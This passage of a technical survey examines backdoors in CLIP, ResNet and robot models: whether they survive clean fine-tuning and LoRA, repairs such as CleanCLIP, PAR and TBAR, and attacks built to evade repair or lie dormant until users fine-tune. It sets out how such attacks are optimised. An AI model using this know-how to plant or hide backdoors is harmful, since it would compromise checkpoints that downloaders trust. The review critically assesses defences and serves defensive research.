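with a maximum of 100%. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the attacked robot succeeded 2.0% of the time with the trigger and 95.6% without it, while a clean one succeeded 96.2% and 96.9% of the time. This gives $(1-0.020/0.962)\times(0.956/0.969)$, or 96.6%. A robot that does nothing useful when it sees the trigger scores as well as one that carries out the attacker's chosen movement. The rate is therefore closer to the untargeted measures described earlier than to the share of images that a classifier calls "banana".

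In the most informative experiment, Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor in the stable parts of the model, in the whole model or in the parts that fine-tuning changes most, and kept everything else the same. They then fine-tuned each version on the same clean data.

| Parts that carry the backdoor | Average ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Stable parts | 95.3% |
| Whole model | 42.2% |
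| Heavily updated parts | 10.8% |

The order matches the calculation's prediction. But these rates were all measured after the user's fine-tuning, so the 10.8% might be low partly because the backdoor was already weak before it.

Nobody has repeated this comparison on CLIP classifiers, but the pattern it relies on probably holds there too, because a new classification layer has to be trained from scratch, while a low learning rate keeps the encoder close to its pretrained weights.

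### Ordinary backdoors after LoRA

LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds $B(Ah)$ to the layer's output, so it doesn't affect how the layer processes any component of the input $h$ that $A$ maps to zero. In the earlier example, with 768 inputs and a rank of 16, $A$ maps at least 752 of the 768 dimensions to zero. A random direction has, on average, about 2% of its squared length in the other 16.

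A trigger's direction isn't random, and if it overlaps with features that the user's task needs, LoRA can change how the layer treats it. Some backdoors should therefore survive LoRA and others disappear, depending on the task. Li and colleagues (AAAI 2026) found this when they tested several ordinary backdoors as baselines for their own attack, which fine-tuning activates. After LoRA, the attack success rates of the ordinary backdoors ranged from 4.49% to more than 99%, depending on the attack and the dataset.

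Survival rates vary so widely that any single rate is nearly useless to someone deciding whether to trust a checkpoint, because that person knows the dataset but not the attack.

### Repair with a self-supervised loss

Because ordinary fine-tuning is unreliable at removing backdoors, researchers have designed training methods for this purpose. CleanCLIP, by Bansal and colleagues, requires clean image–caption pairs but no class labels or knowledge of the trigger. It adds a self-supervised loss to the usual contrastive loss. It makes an altered copy of each image, for instance by changing the colours, and trains the encoder to match the image with its own copy rather than with copies of other images. It does the same for captions.

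Write $v_j$ and $w_j$ for the embeddings of image $j$ and its caption, a tilde for the altered copy and $\tau$ for the temperature. With $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ for the usual loss, the method minimises

$$\lambda_1L_{\text{CLIP}}-\frac{\lambda_2}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_j\cdot\tilde v_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{v_j\cdot\tilde v_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{w_j\cdot\tilde w_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{w_j\cdot\tilde w_k/\tau}}\right]$$

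The added terms train each encoder on its own kind of data, without comparing images with captions. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that this should weaken a backdoor, because a backdoor is a false link between an image and a caption. On the four backdoors in the table above, CleanCLIP reduced the ASR to between 0.1% and 11.08%, and zero-shot accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The self-supervised loss alone brought the ASR below 1%, but accuracy dropped from about 19% to between 11% and 13%, because the encoders also lost some of the true links between images and captions.

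The results depended on the amount and source of the clean data. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch backdoor still worked 53% of the time, although the warping backdoor had almost disappeared. When the clean pairs came from COCO rather than from the original training set, the patch backdoor worked 29.31% of the time and average accuracy fell to 15%. Few users have 100,000 clean captioned images that resemble the publisher's training data.

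Bansal and colleagues also simulated a malicious publisher. They fine-tuned OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP model on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, which gave an ASR of 94.6%. Fine-tuning it with CleanCLIP on 250,000 clean pairs reduced this to 17%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can submit many images would still succeed with about one in six.

Whether the repair works also depends on how the publisher trained the model. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (2023), Verma, Bhatt and colleagues found that CleanCLIP largely failed on models pretrained with stronger objectives, such as the contrastive loss combined with a self-supervised one. The gradient calculation suggests that if a model has already reduced the self-supervised loss while learning the backdoor, applying that loss again produces only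 small gradients and changes the weights very little. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, including the self-supervised loss in pretraining did not stop three of the four backdoors from forming. Downloaders usually can't choose the pretraining objective, and the stronger objectives produce more accurate models, which people prefer to download.

### Pushing the model away from its poisoned state

*Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) offers a different explanation for CleanCLIP's success. The altered copies of images contain strong distortions, some of which resemble the noise in common test triggers, so the model may simply be learning to ignore such noise.

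To test this, they replaced the random noise in the standard attacks with regular patterns that the distortions do not resemble, and CleanCLIP worked much less well. For one such trigger, a patch, they raised the weight of the self-supervised loss until the model's ordinary accuracy suffered, but the ASR hardly changed. When they added the pattern to the distortions, CleanCLIP could remove a backdoor that used it. It still failed on a different structured trigger, which limits this fix because a defender cannot list every pattern in advance.

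Their own method, PAR, makes no guess about the trigger. It trains on clean pairs with the usual loss while pushing the model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned model it started from. For the image encoder, the distance is

$$S=\operatorname{mean}_x\,\lVert f(x)-f_{P}(x)\rVert^2=2-2\operatorname{mean}_x\cos\left(f(x),f_{P}(x)\right)$$

where $f_P$ is the poisoned encoder, $f$ is the one in training, and both give embeddings of length one. The text encoder has a similar term. PAR rewards distance up to a threshold. Beyond it, only the usual loss remains, and the model recovers its accuracy.

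PAR forces the embeddings to move, rather than relying on clean data to produce a gradient that happens to oppose the backdoor. Singh and colleagues compared it with CleanCLIP on poisoned versions of a pretrained CLIP model, and the table shows results for three of the triggers.

| Trigger | ASR before repair | ASR after CleanCLIP | ASR after PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
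| Noise blended in | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Overlaid text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

PAR did better each time, with slightly higher accuracy than CleanCLIP. But the overlaid text still worked nearly one time in five.

The method also assumes that moving the embeddings far enough will destroy the backdoor, which Singh and colleagues state but do not prove. In principle, training could rotate the image and text embeddings together, so that every embedding ended up far from where it started while all the similarities, including those between triggered images and "banana", stayed the same. The results suggest that this does not usually happen, though an attacker might try to encourage it.

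PAR can work without real data, which may be its most useful property for ordinary users. Singh and colleagues used a text-to-image model to generate images from captions, then used these pairs for the repair. This completely removed the structured-patch backdoor from a ResNet-50 model. A user without a large clean dataset could do the same, provided the image generator is trustworthy.

### Subtracting the backdoor, and what repair costs

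Fine-tuning on clean data to remove a backdoor lowers accuracy even when the model has no backdoor. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues applied several defences to OpenAI's ResNet-50 model without poisoning it first. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.69% to 55.38% with plain contrastive fine-tuning and to 55.44% with CleanCLIP. A careful user who does not know whether a checkpoint has a backdoor would have to accept that loss every time.

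Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, tried to avoid this by removing only the backdoor. Their method, TBAR, starts from the observation that the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning often represents the task it has learned, and that subtracting this difference makes the model forget the task. They treat the backdoor as one more task. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model, with weights $\theta_b$, on a small set of triggered images labelled with the target class. This makes the backdoor stronger and gives new weights $\theta_{b+t}$. The repaired model is

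$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_b-\alpha\left(\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b\right)$$

so it moves from $\theta_b$ in the opposite direction. The defender chooses the factor $\alpha$ on a small validation set.

This works only if the backdoor and the ordinary abilities occupy separate directions in weight space. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested it on ViT-B/32 image encoders that they fine-tuned on three classification datasets, with 3% of the training images poisoned. With 2,000 triggered images, TBAR reduced ASRs of 91% or more to less than 2% for all three kinds of trigger. The models kept 95% to 99% of their clean accuracy. On ImageNet with a patch trigger, for example, accuracy fell from 67.23% to 63.85%.

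That loss of 3.4 points is not obviously smaller than the loss from clean-data repair, although the experiments are too different to compare directly. The saving in data is clearer. In tests on models trained with captions, TBAR did better than clean-data repair while using less than 2% as much data.

These results assume that the defender knows the trigger, which is realistic after someone has discovered an attack but not when a user only suspects one. If the trigger is unknown, Abdelraheem and colleagues first use trigger inversion to find a stand-in for it. They report that this also removes the backdoor and keeps more than 90% of clean accuracy. However, if inversion finds a pattern unrelated to the real trigger, the subtraction will remove something other than the backdoor.

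Once one defender has found a trigger, others may be able to reuse the work. Abdelraheem and colleagues took the direction they had extracted from an ImageNet model and subtracted it from models trained on other datasets with the same kind of backdoor. The subtraction remained effective, even on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, where the same trigger led to a different target class.

### Attacks designed to survive repair

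Most of these tests use backdoors with triggers that the attacker fixed in advance. In Liang et al.'s BadCLIP (2024), an early attack on CLIP designed to survive fine-tuning, the attacker first adjusts the trigger on the clean model so that triggered images already lie closer to both the descriptions and the real pictures of the target class. As with BadVision, planting the backdoor then takes smaller changes to the weights, which leaves fine-tuning less to undo. The backdoor also relies on features that the model uses to recognise real images of the target class, bananas, and clean training does not penalise those features.

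Its successor, BadCLIP++, adds terms that gather the embeddings of triggered images into a tight cluster near those of the target class. If the attacker controls training, two more terms strengthen the match between triggered images and their captions and keep the weights close to those of the clean model. Liang and colleagues planted these and other backdoors in OpenAI's ResNet-50 model and tried to remove them with 100,000 clean pairs. CleanerCLIP is a later version of CleanCLIP that also trains on deliberately altered captions.

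| Attack | ASR with no repair | ASR after contrastive fine-tuning | ASR after CleanCLIP | ASR after CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise patch | 97.00% | 64.52% | 17.13% | 38.77% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 53.21% | 15.23% | 32.69% |
| Liang et al.'s BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% | 1.61% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.32% |

CleanCLIP removes most of the simple patch backdoor but hardly affects Liang et al.'s BadCLIP, which CleanerCLIP almost eliminates. CleanerCLIP is less effective than CleanCLIP against the patch, however. CleanerCLIP and Liang et al.'s BadCLIP also share some authors, who knew which attack they were defending against and later designed BadCLIP++ to withstand CleanerCLIP.

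Contrastive fine-tuning reduced the success of Liang and colleagues' patch backdoor by about a third, but it had almost no effect on a similar backdoor in Bansal and colleagues' tests. Liang and colleagues planted their backdoor by briefly fine-tuning a clean model, whereas Bansal and colleagues' model learned it over the whole of pretraining. Fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor more easily when a publisher adds it after pretraining, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

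A trigger adjusted on the clean model might work partly as an adversarial example, in which case removing the backdoor would not stop it. This seems unlikely for Liang et al.'s BadCLIP, because Xiang and colleagues found that its trigger did no better than chance when both encoders were clean. Liang and colleagues do not report this figure for BadCLIP++, so its near-perfect survival may be partly due to the trigger itself.

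How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on how much the attacker controls. Without the two terms that require control of the training, BadCLIP++ had an ASR of 98.92% before repair and 81.13% after CleanCLIP. Adding the first term, which matches triggered images with their captions, raised the ASR after CleanCLIP to 99.98%. An attacker who can only add examples to a dataset would be limited to the 81.13% rate, which is still high.

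The abstract of *BadCLIP++* claims an ASR above 99.90% under nineteen defences. The detailed results do not support this. Eleven of the nineteen are detectors or data filters, and for those Liang and colleagues measured how often they caught the attack. The other eight try to remove the backdoor or prevent the model from learning it. BadCLIP++ exceeded 99.90% against four of them:

- **Above 99.90%:** contrastive fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and two other methods.
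- **Between 96% and 99%:** CleanerCLIP (96.32%), RoCLIP (97.05%) and an unlearning method called UBT (98.67%).
- **Near zero:** SafeCLIP (0.37%).

SafeCLIP succeeded, but its zero-shot accuracy fell to 15.21%, and Liang and colleagues consider the resulting model almost unusable. Someone who downloads a checkpoint also cannot apply SafeCLIP or the other pretraining defences. Even with the claim corrected, the BadCLIP++ backdoor survived every repair in the comparison that a downloader could realistically carry out.

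The comparison leaves out important repairs, including PAR and TBAR. Its plain fine-tuning used captions, an approach that had also failed against ordinary backdoors in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Liang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen encoder, where BadCLIP++ reached 87.43% on ImageNet and 47.80% on CIFAR-10. They did not fine-tune the encoder itself on labelled images, which had removed all four backdoors in *CleanCLIP*. Many users fine-tune this way, so the most practical question about BadCLIP++, whether it survives such fine-tuning, remains open.

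### Testing the BadCLIP++ theorem

Liang and colleagues also offer a proof that clean fine-tuning will not weaken their backdoor. It uses the same calculation as above but includes a limit on the part that the first-order approximation ignores. For one training step,

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\le-\eta\,g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\,\eta^2\lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2$$

Here $\kappa$ is the greatest curvature of the backdoor's loss near the current weights, or how sharply its slope can change. If the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough, the right-hand side is negative and the backdoor's loss must fall.

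The proof of alignment works with average embeddings. Let $u$ be the difference between the average embedding of clean target-class images and that of other clean images, with length $m$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average triggered embedding and the clean target-class average, with length at most $\varepsilon$. The proof takes $u$ as the direction in which clean training pushes the embeddings and $u+\Delta$ as the direction for the backdoor. Their dot product satisfies

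$$u\cdot(u+\Delta)\ge m^2-m\varepsilon=m(m-\varepsilon)$$

which is positive if the triggered images lie closer to the target class than the target class does to everything else. With $m=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, for instance, the dot product is at least 0.15.

To move from a claim about embeddings to one about weights, the proof requires the stronger condition $m>K\varepsilon$. $K$, written $\kappa(G)$ in the paper, compares how strongly a change in the weights can move the embeddings in the most and least responsive directions. If $K$ were only 10 in the same example, $m = 0.5$ would have to exceed $K\varepsilon = 2$, so the guarantee would not apply. Liang and colleagues do not report $K$ for their model, and in large networks it could be far higher than 10.

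Two of the simplifications are harder to accept. The proof takes $u$ as the direction of clean training, which assumes that the user is training the model to separate the target class from everything else. A user who sorts photographs of damaged cars has no bananas in the data, so there is no such direction. The proof also assumes that a change in the weights moves clean and triggered embeddings in the same way. This is close to assuming the conclusion, since a backdoor exists because the network processes triggered images differently.

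Liang and colleagues measured the actual gradients on batches of clean images and their triggered copies. They did this only where the triggered embeddings were already close to the target class, which is a condition of the theorem.

| Model | Average $\cos\theta$ | Batches with $\cos\theta>0$ |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 0.035 | 75.0% |
| BadCLIP++ after CleanCLIP | 0.045 | 92.2% |
| Liang et al.'s BadCLIP | −0.001 | 42.2% |
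| Liang et al.'s BadCLIP after CleanCLIP | −0.008 | 39.1% |

If the theorem's conditions had held throughout, the cosine would never have been negative for BadCLIP++, but it was zero or negative in a quarter of the batches. The average cosine was 0.035, which corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees. The gradients align slightly, and more than for the older attack, but they are closer to unrelated than to aligned.

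Such weak alignment makes the condition on step size very strict. Rearranging the inequality, the guarantee requires

$$\eta\le\frac{2\cos\theta\,\lVert g_{\text{bd}}\rVert}{\kappa\,\lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert}$$

Liang and colleagues estimated the greatest curvature of the BadCLIP++ loss at 160,000. If the two gradients are equally long, a cosine of 0.035 between them limits the proof to learning rates of at most about 0.00000044. Their clean fine-tuning used 0.0000045, about ten times that limit. The comparison is rough because their optimiser rescales each step and they do not report the gradients' lengths. The limit is also pessimistic, since clean training will rarely move the weights in the direction of greatest curvature. Still, the proof does not cover the fine-tuning in which they observed the backdoor surviving.

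The proof therefore does little to explain why BadCLIP++ persists, and the table suggests that alignment is not necessary for persistence. Liang et al.'s BadCLIP had an average cosine of practically zero, and slightly more than half of the batches did not favour the backdoor, yet its ASR was still 92.50% after contrastive fine-tuning and 89.60% after CleanCLIP.

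## Experiments with backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Almost all the backdoors described so far already work in the released checkpoint, so a user who happened to try the right trigger would see them. A dormant backdoor does nothing until the user fine-tunes the checkpoint, which activates the backdoor even though the user's data are clean.

### Simulating the user's training

Attackers can't run the user's training in advance, so they imitate it by copying the weights they plan to release and training the copy on their own data. They check what the trigger does in the copy, then adjust the original weights so that the trigger fails before training and works afterward. They repeat this process many times.

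The calculation used earlier for a single clean training step shows what they are looking for:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta-\eta\,g_{\text{clean}})\approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}$$

The left side is the backdoor's loss after the user's step, which the attacker wants to be low. But the loss in the released checkpoint, $L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)$, has to be high so that the trigger doesn't work yet. Both are possible only if the last term is large, so the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor have to point in similar directions.

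In the earlier invented example, aligned gradients lowered the backdoor's loss by 0.02 per step. Suppose the released model gives the target class a probability of 1% on a triggered image, a loss of 4.61. If the gradients stayed aligned, 225 steps of clean training would reduce the loss to 0.11 and raise the probability to 90%. Real gradients change as the weights change, so attackers usually simulate several training steps.

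### Latent Backdoor and Hibernated Backdoor

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li et al., 2019) introduced the first attack of this kind, Latent Backdoor, which does not simulate training. It targets people who download an image classifier, replace its last layer and train only the last few layers on their own classes. The attacker picks a target class that the released model lacks, such as a person missing from a face-recognition model's classes. They train an inner layer to respond to faces containing the trigger as it does to photographs of that person, then restore the original output layer. Because the released model has no label for the target, nobody can find the backdoor by testing its labels. The backdoor becomes active when a user later adds that person to the system.

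Latent Backdoor succeeded at least 96.6% of the time on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. The attacker can also target several possible future classes at once. In a test with politicians' faces, the success rate stayed near 100% with up to three targets and was still 60% with nine.

The attack works only if the user leaves the early layers unchanged. In the face-recognition test, Yao and colleagues planted the backdoor in the 14th of 16 layers. The backdoor always worked when the user trained only the last two layers, and never worked when the user trained any layer before the 14th. Full fine-tuning of a CLIP checkpoint changes every layer, so it should remove this kind of backdoor.

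In *Hibernated Backdoor*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2022) maximised the mutual information between the gradients of regular and malicious data, which measures how much information one gives about the other. They aimed to make training on regular data also move the weights towards the backdoor. However, the attacker needs data much like the user's, because different data produce different gradients.

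*Watch your steps* (2025) introduced FAB, a later attack on language models that simulates the user's training as described above. FAB doesn't need a trigger in the input, because the model misbehaves for everyone once the user has fine-tuned it.

### A dormant backdoor in CLIP

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2026, applied the simulation to CLIP. Their attack has two nested optimisations. The inner one takes the current weights $\theta$ and runs several steps of ordinary training on ImageNet, which stands in for the user's unknown data. Call the resulting weights $T(\theta)$. The outer one adjusts $\theta$ and the trigger $\delta$ together to minimise

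$$L_{\text{bd}}\left(T(\theta),\delta\right)+\lambda_u\,L_{\text{clean}}\left(T(\theta)\right)+\lambda_s\,D\left(\theta_0,\theta\right)$$

The first term makes the trigger work after the simulated training. The second keeps the trained model accurate on ordinary images, so that the user is satisfied with it. The third keeps the released model's predictions close to those of the clean model $\theta_0$, so that the checkpoint looks normal before anyone trains it. $D$ measures how far the two models' predictions differ.

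In the main test, the attacker used only ImageNet, and the user used LoRA to fine-tune the ViT-B/16 checkpoint on one of five other datasets. The figures are averages of three runs.

| User's dataset | Accuracy, clean checkpoint | Accuracy, attacked checkpoint | ASR before LoRA | ASR after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 96.26% | 95.64% | 0.13% | 99.16% |
| Flowers102 | 90.63% | 88.86% | 0.11% | 99.19% |
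| Food101 | 84.88% | 85.23% | 0.61% | 99.63% |
| Oxford Pets | 92.36% | 92.03% | 0.12% | 99.58% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 75.56% | 76.71% | 0.24% | 99.67% |

On every dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 1% before the user fine-tuned the checkpoint and above 99% afterwards. Accuracy fell by at most 1.8 percentage points and sometimes rose. The checkpoint passed all seven defences that Li and colleagues tried.

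The published formula does not fully explain these results. None of its terms penalises a trigger that already works in the released checkpoint, since $D$ compares the two models only on images without the trigger. An ordinary backdoor that worked both before and after training could therefore score well on all three terms.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using Caltech101:

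| Version of the attack | Clean accuracy | ASR before LoRA | ASR after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.83% | 0.28% | 99.52% |
| Without simulated training | 89.12% | 84.95% | 94.32% |
| Without the third term | 93.02% | 99.21% | 99.98% |
| Without the second term | 52.43% | 0.19% | 100% |

Without the simulation, the backdoor still worked 94% of the time after LoRA, but it was also active from the start. The simulation therefore seems to matter more for keeping the backdoor dormant than for making it survive. The third term matters just as much for dormancy, but it is unclear why, since that term does not depend on the trigger.

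Li and colleagues also do not report how often the trigger fools clean models, although they list those models' accuracy after LoRA. They optimised the trigger for use on fine-tuned models, so it might act as an adversarial example and fool some models fine-tuned from the genuine CLIP checkpoint. It is therefore uncertain how much of the 99% comes from the altered weights.

Other tests varied the user's training method. The attack success rate was 96.50% after full fine-tuning and 94.14% after prompt learning. These tests were easier for the attacker because the attacker's images and the user's both came from Caltech101, though from different classes. The users also had only 16 labelled images per class. The results suggest that the attack does not depend on LoRA, but it might not survive full fine-tuning on a large dataset that the attacker has never seen.

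The paper describes the attack as requiring "no prior knowledge of downstream tasks", but this is doubtful for the target class, which was always the first class of the user's dataset. Li and colleagues do not explain how a trigger optimised only on ImageNet came to target the first class in a dataset of flowers or pet breeds. They argue that a common concept such as "dog" has similar embeddings in different datasets, but that would help an attacker only if the user's task included the class the attacker had chosen.

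### Hiding a backdoor from full fine-tuning

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, set out to build a dormant backdoor that works after users retrain the whole encoder on thousands of images. Their attacker knows the general task and the target class, and has a small set of similar images but none of the user's own. The attack has three stages:

1. **Choosing the trigger.** The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the clean model on their own images. They then search for a faint pattern that makes the copies choose the target class but leaves the original model unaffected.
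2. **Poisoning.** They train the encoder on the user's kind of task and on the backdoor at the same time, while keeping it close to the original.
3. **Hiding.** They train it again so that triggered images no longer get the target class, then release it.

One main task was to recognise tumours in microscope images of lymph-node tissue from the Camelyon17 dataset. The target class was "no tumour", so an attack would make the system miss cancers. The other main task was to classify aerial and satellite photographs, with "parking lot" as the target class.

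The most striking results come from RESISC, a collection of remote-sensing images in 45 classes. With ResNet-50, the attack success rate rose from 0.01% before the user's fine-tuning to 87.05% after it. With a CLIP image encoder, it rose from 6.11% to 60.41%.

The low rates before training are weaker evidence of dormancy than they look, because both models then classified only about 2% of ordinary RESISC images correctly, no better than guessing among 45 classes. A model that can't recognise a parking lot may fail to give that label to a triggered image even if its encoder responds to the trigger. Li and colleagues' figures for CLIP before LoRA are more informative if, as seems likely, they come from zero-shot classification, which works without fine-tuning. A linear probe on the released encoder would be a better test of dormancy for Jin and colleagues' attack.

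### The flip rate

Even a clean model gives some triggered images the target label, and this baseline rate is high when there are only two classes, as in the tumour task.

In a hypothetical test, a model classifies 1,000 tissue images, half of them tumour-free, with 90% accuracy on each half. Even if the trigger does nothing, the model will label 450 of the tumour-free images and 50 of the tumour images "no tumour". The ASR is therefore 50%, although the attack has failed.

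Jin and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate. In the notation used earlier for ASR, it is

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq y^{\star},\ \hat y(x_i)\neq y^{\star},\ \hat y(x'_i)=y^{\star}\}}{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq y^{\star}\}}$$

where $\#$ means the number of images that meet the conditions. An image counts only if it does not belong to the target class, the model does not give it the target label without the trigger, and the model does give it that label with the trigger. In the invented test, the useless trigger has a flip rate of zero. A perfect trigger would score 90% rather than 100%, because the model already mislabels 50 of the 500 tumour images without it.

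The two measures can differ just as much in practice. When Jin and colleagues tested Latent Backdoor on ResNet-50 with tissue images, its ASR was 57.02% and its flip rate was 1.89%.

The abstract of *Poison-then-Hide* reports success rates of "up to 97%". The highest rate in the detailed results is 97.78%, an ordinary ASR from the tumour task with ResNet-50, where ordinary ASR is least informative. FAB and Hibernated Backdoor scored 97.42% and 97.33% in the same test, so the 97.78% result does not show an advantage for the new attack.

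### New hospitals and new image sources

Jin and colleagues report flip rates for two tests that used images from a new source. In the first, the user trained the model on tissue images from three hospitals and then used it on images from a fourth. The second test is harder for the attacker, who has to prepare the backdoor with images from a different source than the user's. The attacker used RESISC photographs, and the user trained and tested the model on UC Merced, another collection of aerial photographs that also has a class for parking lots.

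The table gives averages over five runs with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows the flip rate of the best-performing earlier targeted attack in each test.

| Model and test | Clean accuracy | Ordinary ASR | Flip rate | Best earlier attack, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, new hospital | 87.95 ± 2.73% | 91.94 ± 7.24% | 71.81 ± 12.26% | 63.26 ± 16.18% (Hibernated) |
| ResNet-50, UC Merced | 89.00 ± 1.72% | 94.11 ± 1.20% | 87.46 ± 1.55% | 17.93 ± 6.58% (FAB) |
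| CLIP, UC Merced | 92.27 ± 0.97% | 61.04 ± 19.57% | 48.91 ± 17.34% | 0.62 ± 0.36% (Latent) |

The attack worked on most images in both tests with ResNet-50. With CLIP, it flipped about half of the UC Merced images, but the interval runs from 32% to 66%, so an attacker could not predict how well it would work on a particular user's model. Jin and colleagues suggest that CLIP is harder to attack because clean fine-tuning changes its internal representations more.

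For CLIP at the new hospital, the ordinary ASR was 73.32 ± 9.94%, and the flip rate was 17.33 points higher than the best earlier attack's. If half of the test images had no tumour, an ASR of 73% means the model labelled at least 47% of the triggered tumour images "no tumour", including some it would have got wrong without the trigger.

The new attack has a clear advantage over earlier attacks on UC Merced, but not on the hospital test. In a separate comparison of ten paired runs, its ordinary ASR with CLIP at the new hospital was 6.8 points higher than FAB's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.0625).

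The "CLIP" model in these experiments is OpenAI's ViT-B/16 image encoder, without the text encoder, after further training as an ImageNet classifier. Its weights and features differ from those of the CLIP checkpoint most people download, so the attack's success rate on that checkpoint could be higher or lower.

### Why the backdoor returns

Jin and colleagues mathematically derive conditions under which the user's model will behave like one of the attacker's simulated copies. They do not explain how the user's clean training restores the backdoor's link between trigger and target, nor do they claim to know why it does.

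During the poisoning stage, the model learned the backdoor long before it learned to classify ordinary RESISC images. Jin and colleagues saved versions from different points in this stage, with similar backdoors but different accuracy on the task, and fine-tuned each one. The more accurate versions tended to have a higher ASR afterwards, with a correlation of 0.54. They think that learning both together ties the backdoor to features that the user's task needs. A compatible explanation is that an encoder that is already accurate on the task may produce smaller gradients in the user's training, so its weights change less.

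As with Li and colleagues' attack, part of the effect might come from the trigger itself rather than the altered weights. The first stage searches for a pattern that fools models fine-tuned from a clean encoder, as an ordinary adversarial example would have to. Jin and colleagues do not report how often the finished trigger fools models fine-tuned from the clean encoder.

Another of their experiments suggests that the weights do matter. They gave the user clean, correctly labeled copies of some of the images the attacker had poisoned.

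| Share of the attacker's poisoned images that the user also has | Flip rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| None | 99.64 ± 0.29% |
| 25% | 45.77 ± 49.58% |
| 50% | 49.38 ± 49.05% |
| 75% | 6.40 ± 9.83% |
| All | 0.00 ± 0.00% |

If the trigger were an adversarial example, a few hundred extra clean images would probably not have stopped it completely. The very wide intervals at 25% and 50% suggest that the backdoor survived almost intact in some runs and vanished in others. An attacker who poisons images from a popular public dataset therefore runs a risk, because the user may train on the same images.

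### A backdoor that needs a prompt

*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) showed that prompt learning can activate a backdoor in a downloaded model, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. In the form of prompt learning studied, the user trains a border of pixels and adds it to every image. The border adapts a frozen ImageNet classifier to a new task, with some of its old labels standing in for the new ones. For example, the classifier might output "goldfish" for images of cars.

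The BadBone attacker alternates between learning a border as the user would and altering the classifier's weights so that images with both the border and the trigger are classified as the target class. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, including how often the trigger fooled a clean model with a learned border.

| User's task | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model |
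|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 51.58% | 91.04% | 12.44% | 98.66% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 57.91% | 93.16% | 22.96% | 99.19% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 75.68% | 95.48% | 10.68% | 96.92% |

The trigger rarely worked on the clean models, so the altered weights must account for most of the attack's success. The backdoored models were also much more accurate than the clean ones because the attacker had already trained them on similar images. A user comparing checkpoints for one of these tasks would probably choose the backdoored one.

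To check that the trigger works only with the border, Yang and colleagues added the trigger to ImageNet photographs and ran the backdoored model on them without a border. The model gave the target label 0.10% of the time, the same as a clean model and no more than chance with a thousand classes. They tested only ImageNet photographs, so the model might still respond to the trigger without a border on images from the user's own task.

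The researchers tested BadBone on ResNet-18, ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained on a larger dataset, and a ResNeXt model trained on Instagram images. They expect the attack to work on CLIP's image encoder but left that for future work. It would need a different training objective, because CLIP users usually learn a text prompt and compare images with class descriptions rather than reusing old labels. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone as a laboratory demonstration, with no known case in a deployed system.

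### What the attacker has to know

All of these attackers publish a checkpoint without seeing the user's data, but they still have to guess something about the user.

| Attack | What the attacker has to guess | What happened when the guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Backdoor | The target class and which layers the user will leave unchanged | 0% ASR after training an earlier layer |
| Hibernated Backdoor | Data close to the user's | Average flip rate of 12.33% (ResNet-50) and 0.02% (CLIP) on UC Merced with RESISC as the attacker's data |
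| Li and colleagues' attack | A target class that the user's task contains | Not tested |
| Poison-then-Hide | The kind of task, the target class and roughly what the images look like | 0.04% flip rate on handwritten digits |
| BadBone | The kind of task and how the user will match old labels to new ones | The model became useless for the task |

The result for handwritten digits shows that training on the same classes as the attacker is not enough to switch on the backdoor. Jin and colleagues prepared a backdoor in ResNet-18 with photographs of house numbers. The flip rate was 45.22% when the user also trained on house numbers, but 0.04% when the user trained on handwritten digits. The ten classes were the same, and the model trained on handwritten digits was 99.39% accurate. The UC Merced images also differed from the attacker's, but they were still photographs taken from above.

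BadBone still worked when the data used to prepare it differed moderately from the user's. When Yang and colleagues prepared it with one set of object photographs and the user worked with another, the ASR was 97.64%, and accuracy was about the same as with a clean model. When they prepared it with faces for a gender-classification task, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 79.26%, but accuracy was only 11.50%, about the same as guessing among ten classes, so no user would keep the model. They acknowledge that the attack may work less well if the user ignores the publisher's instructions for matching labels.

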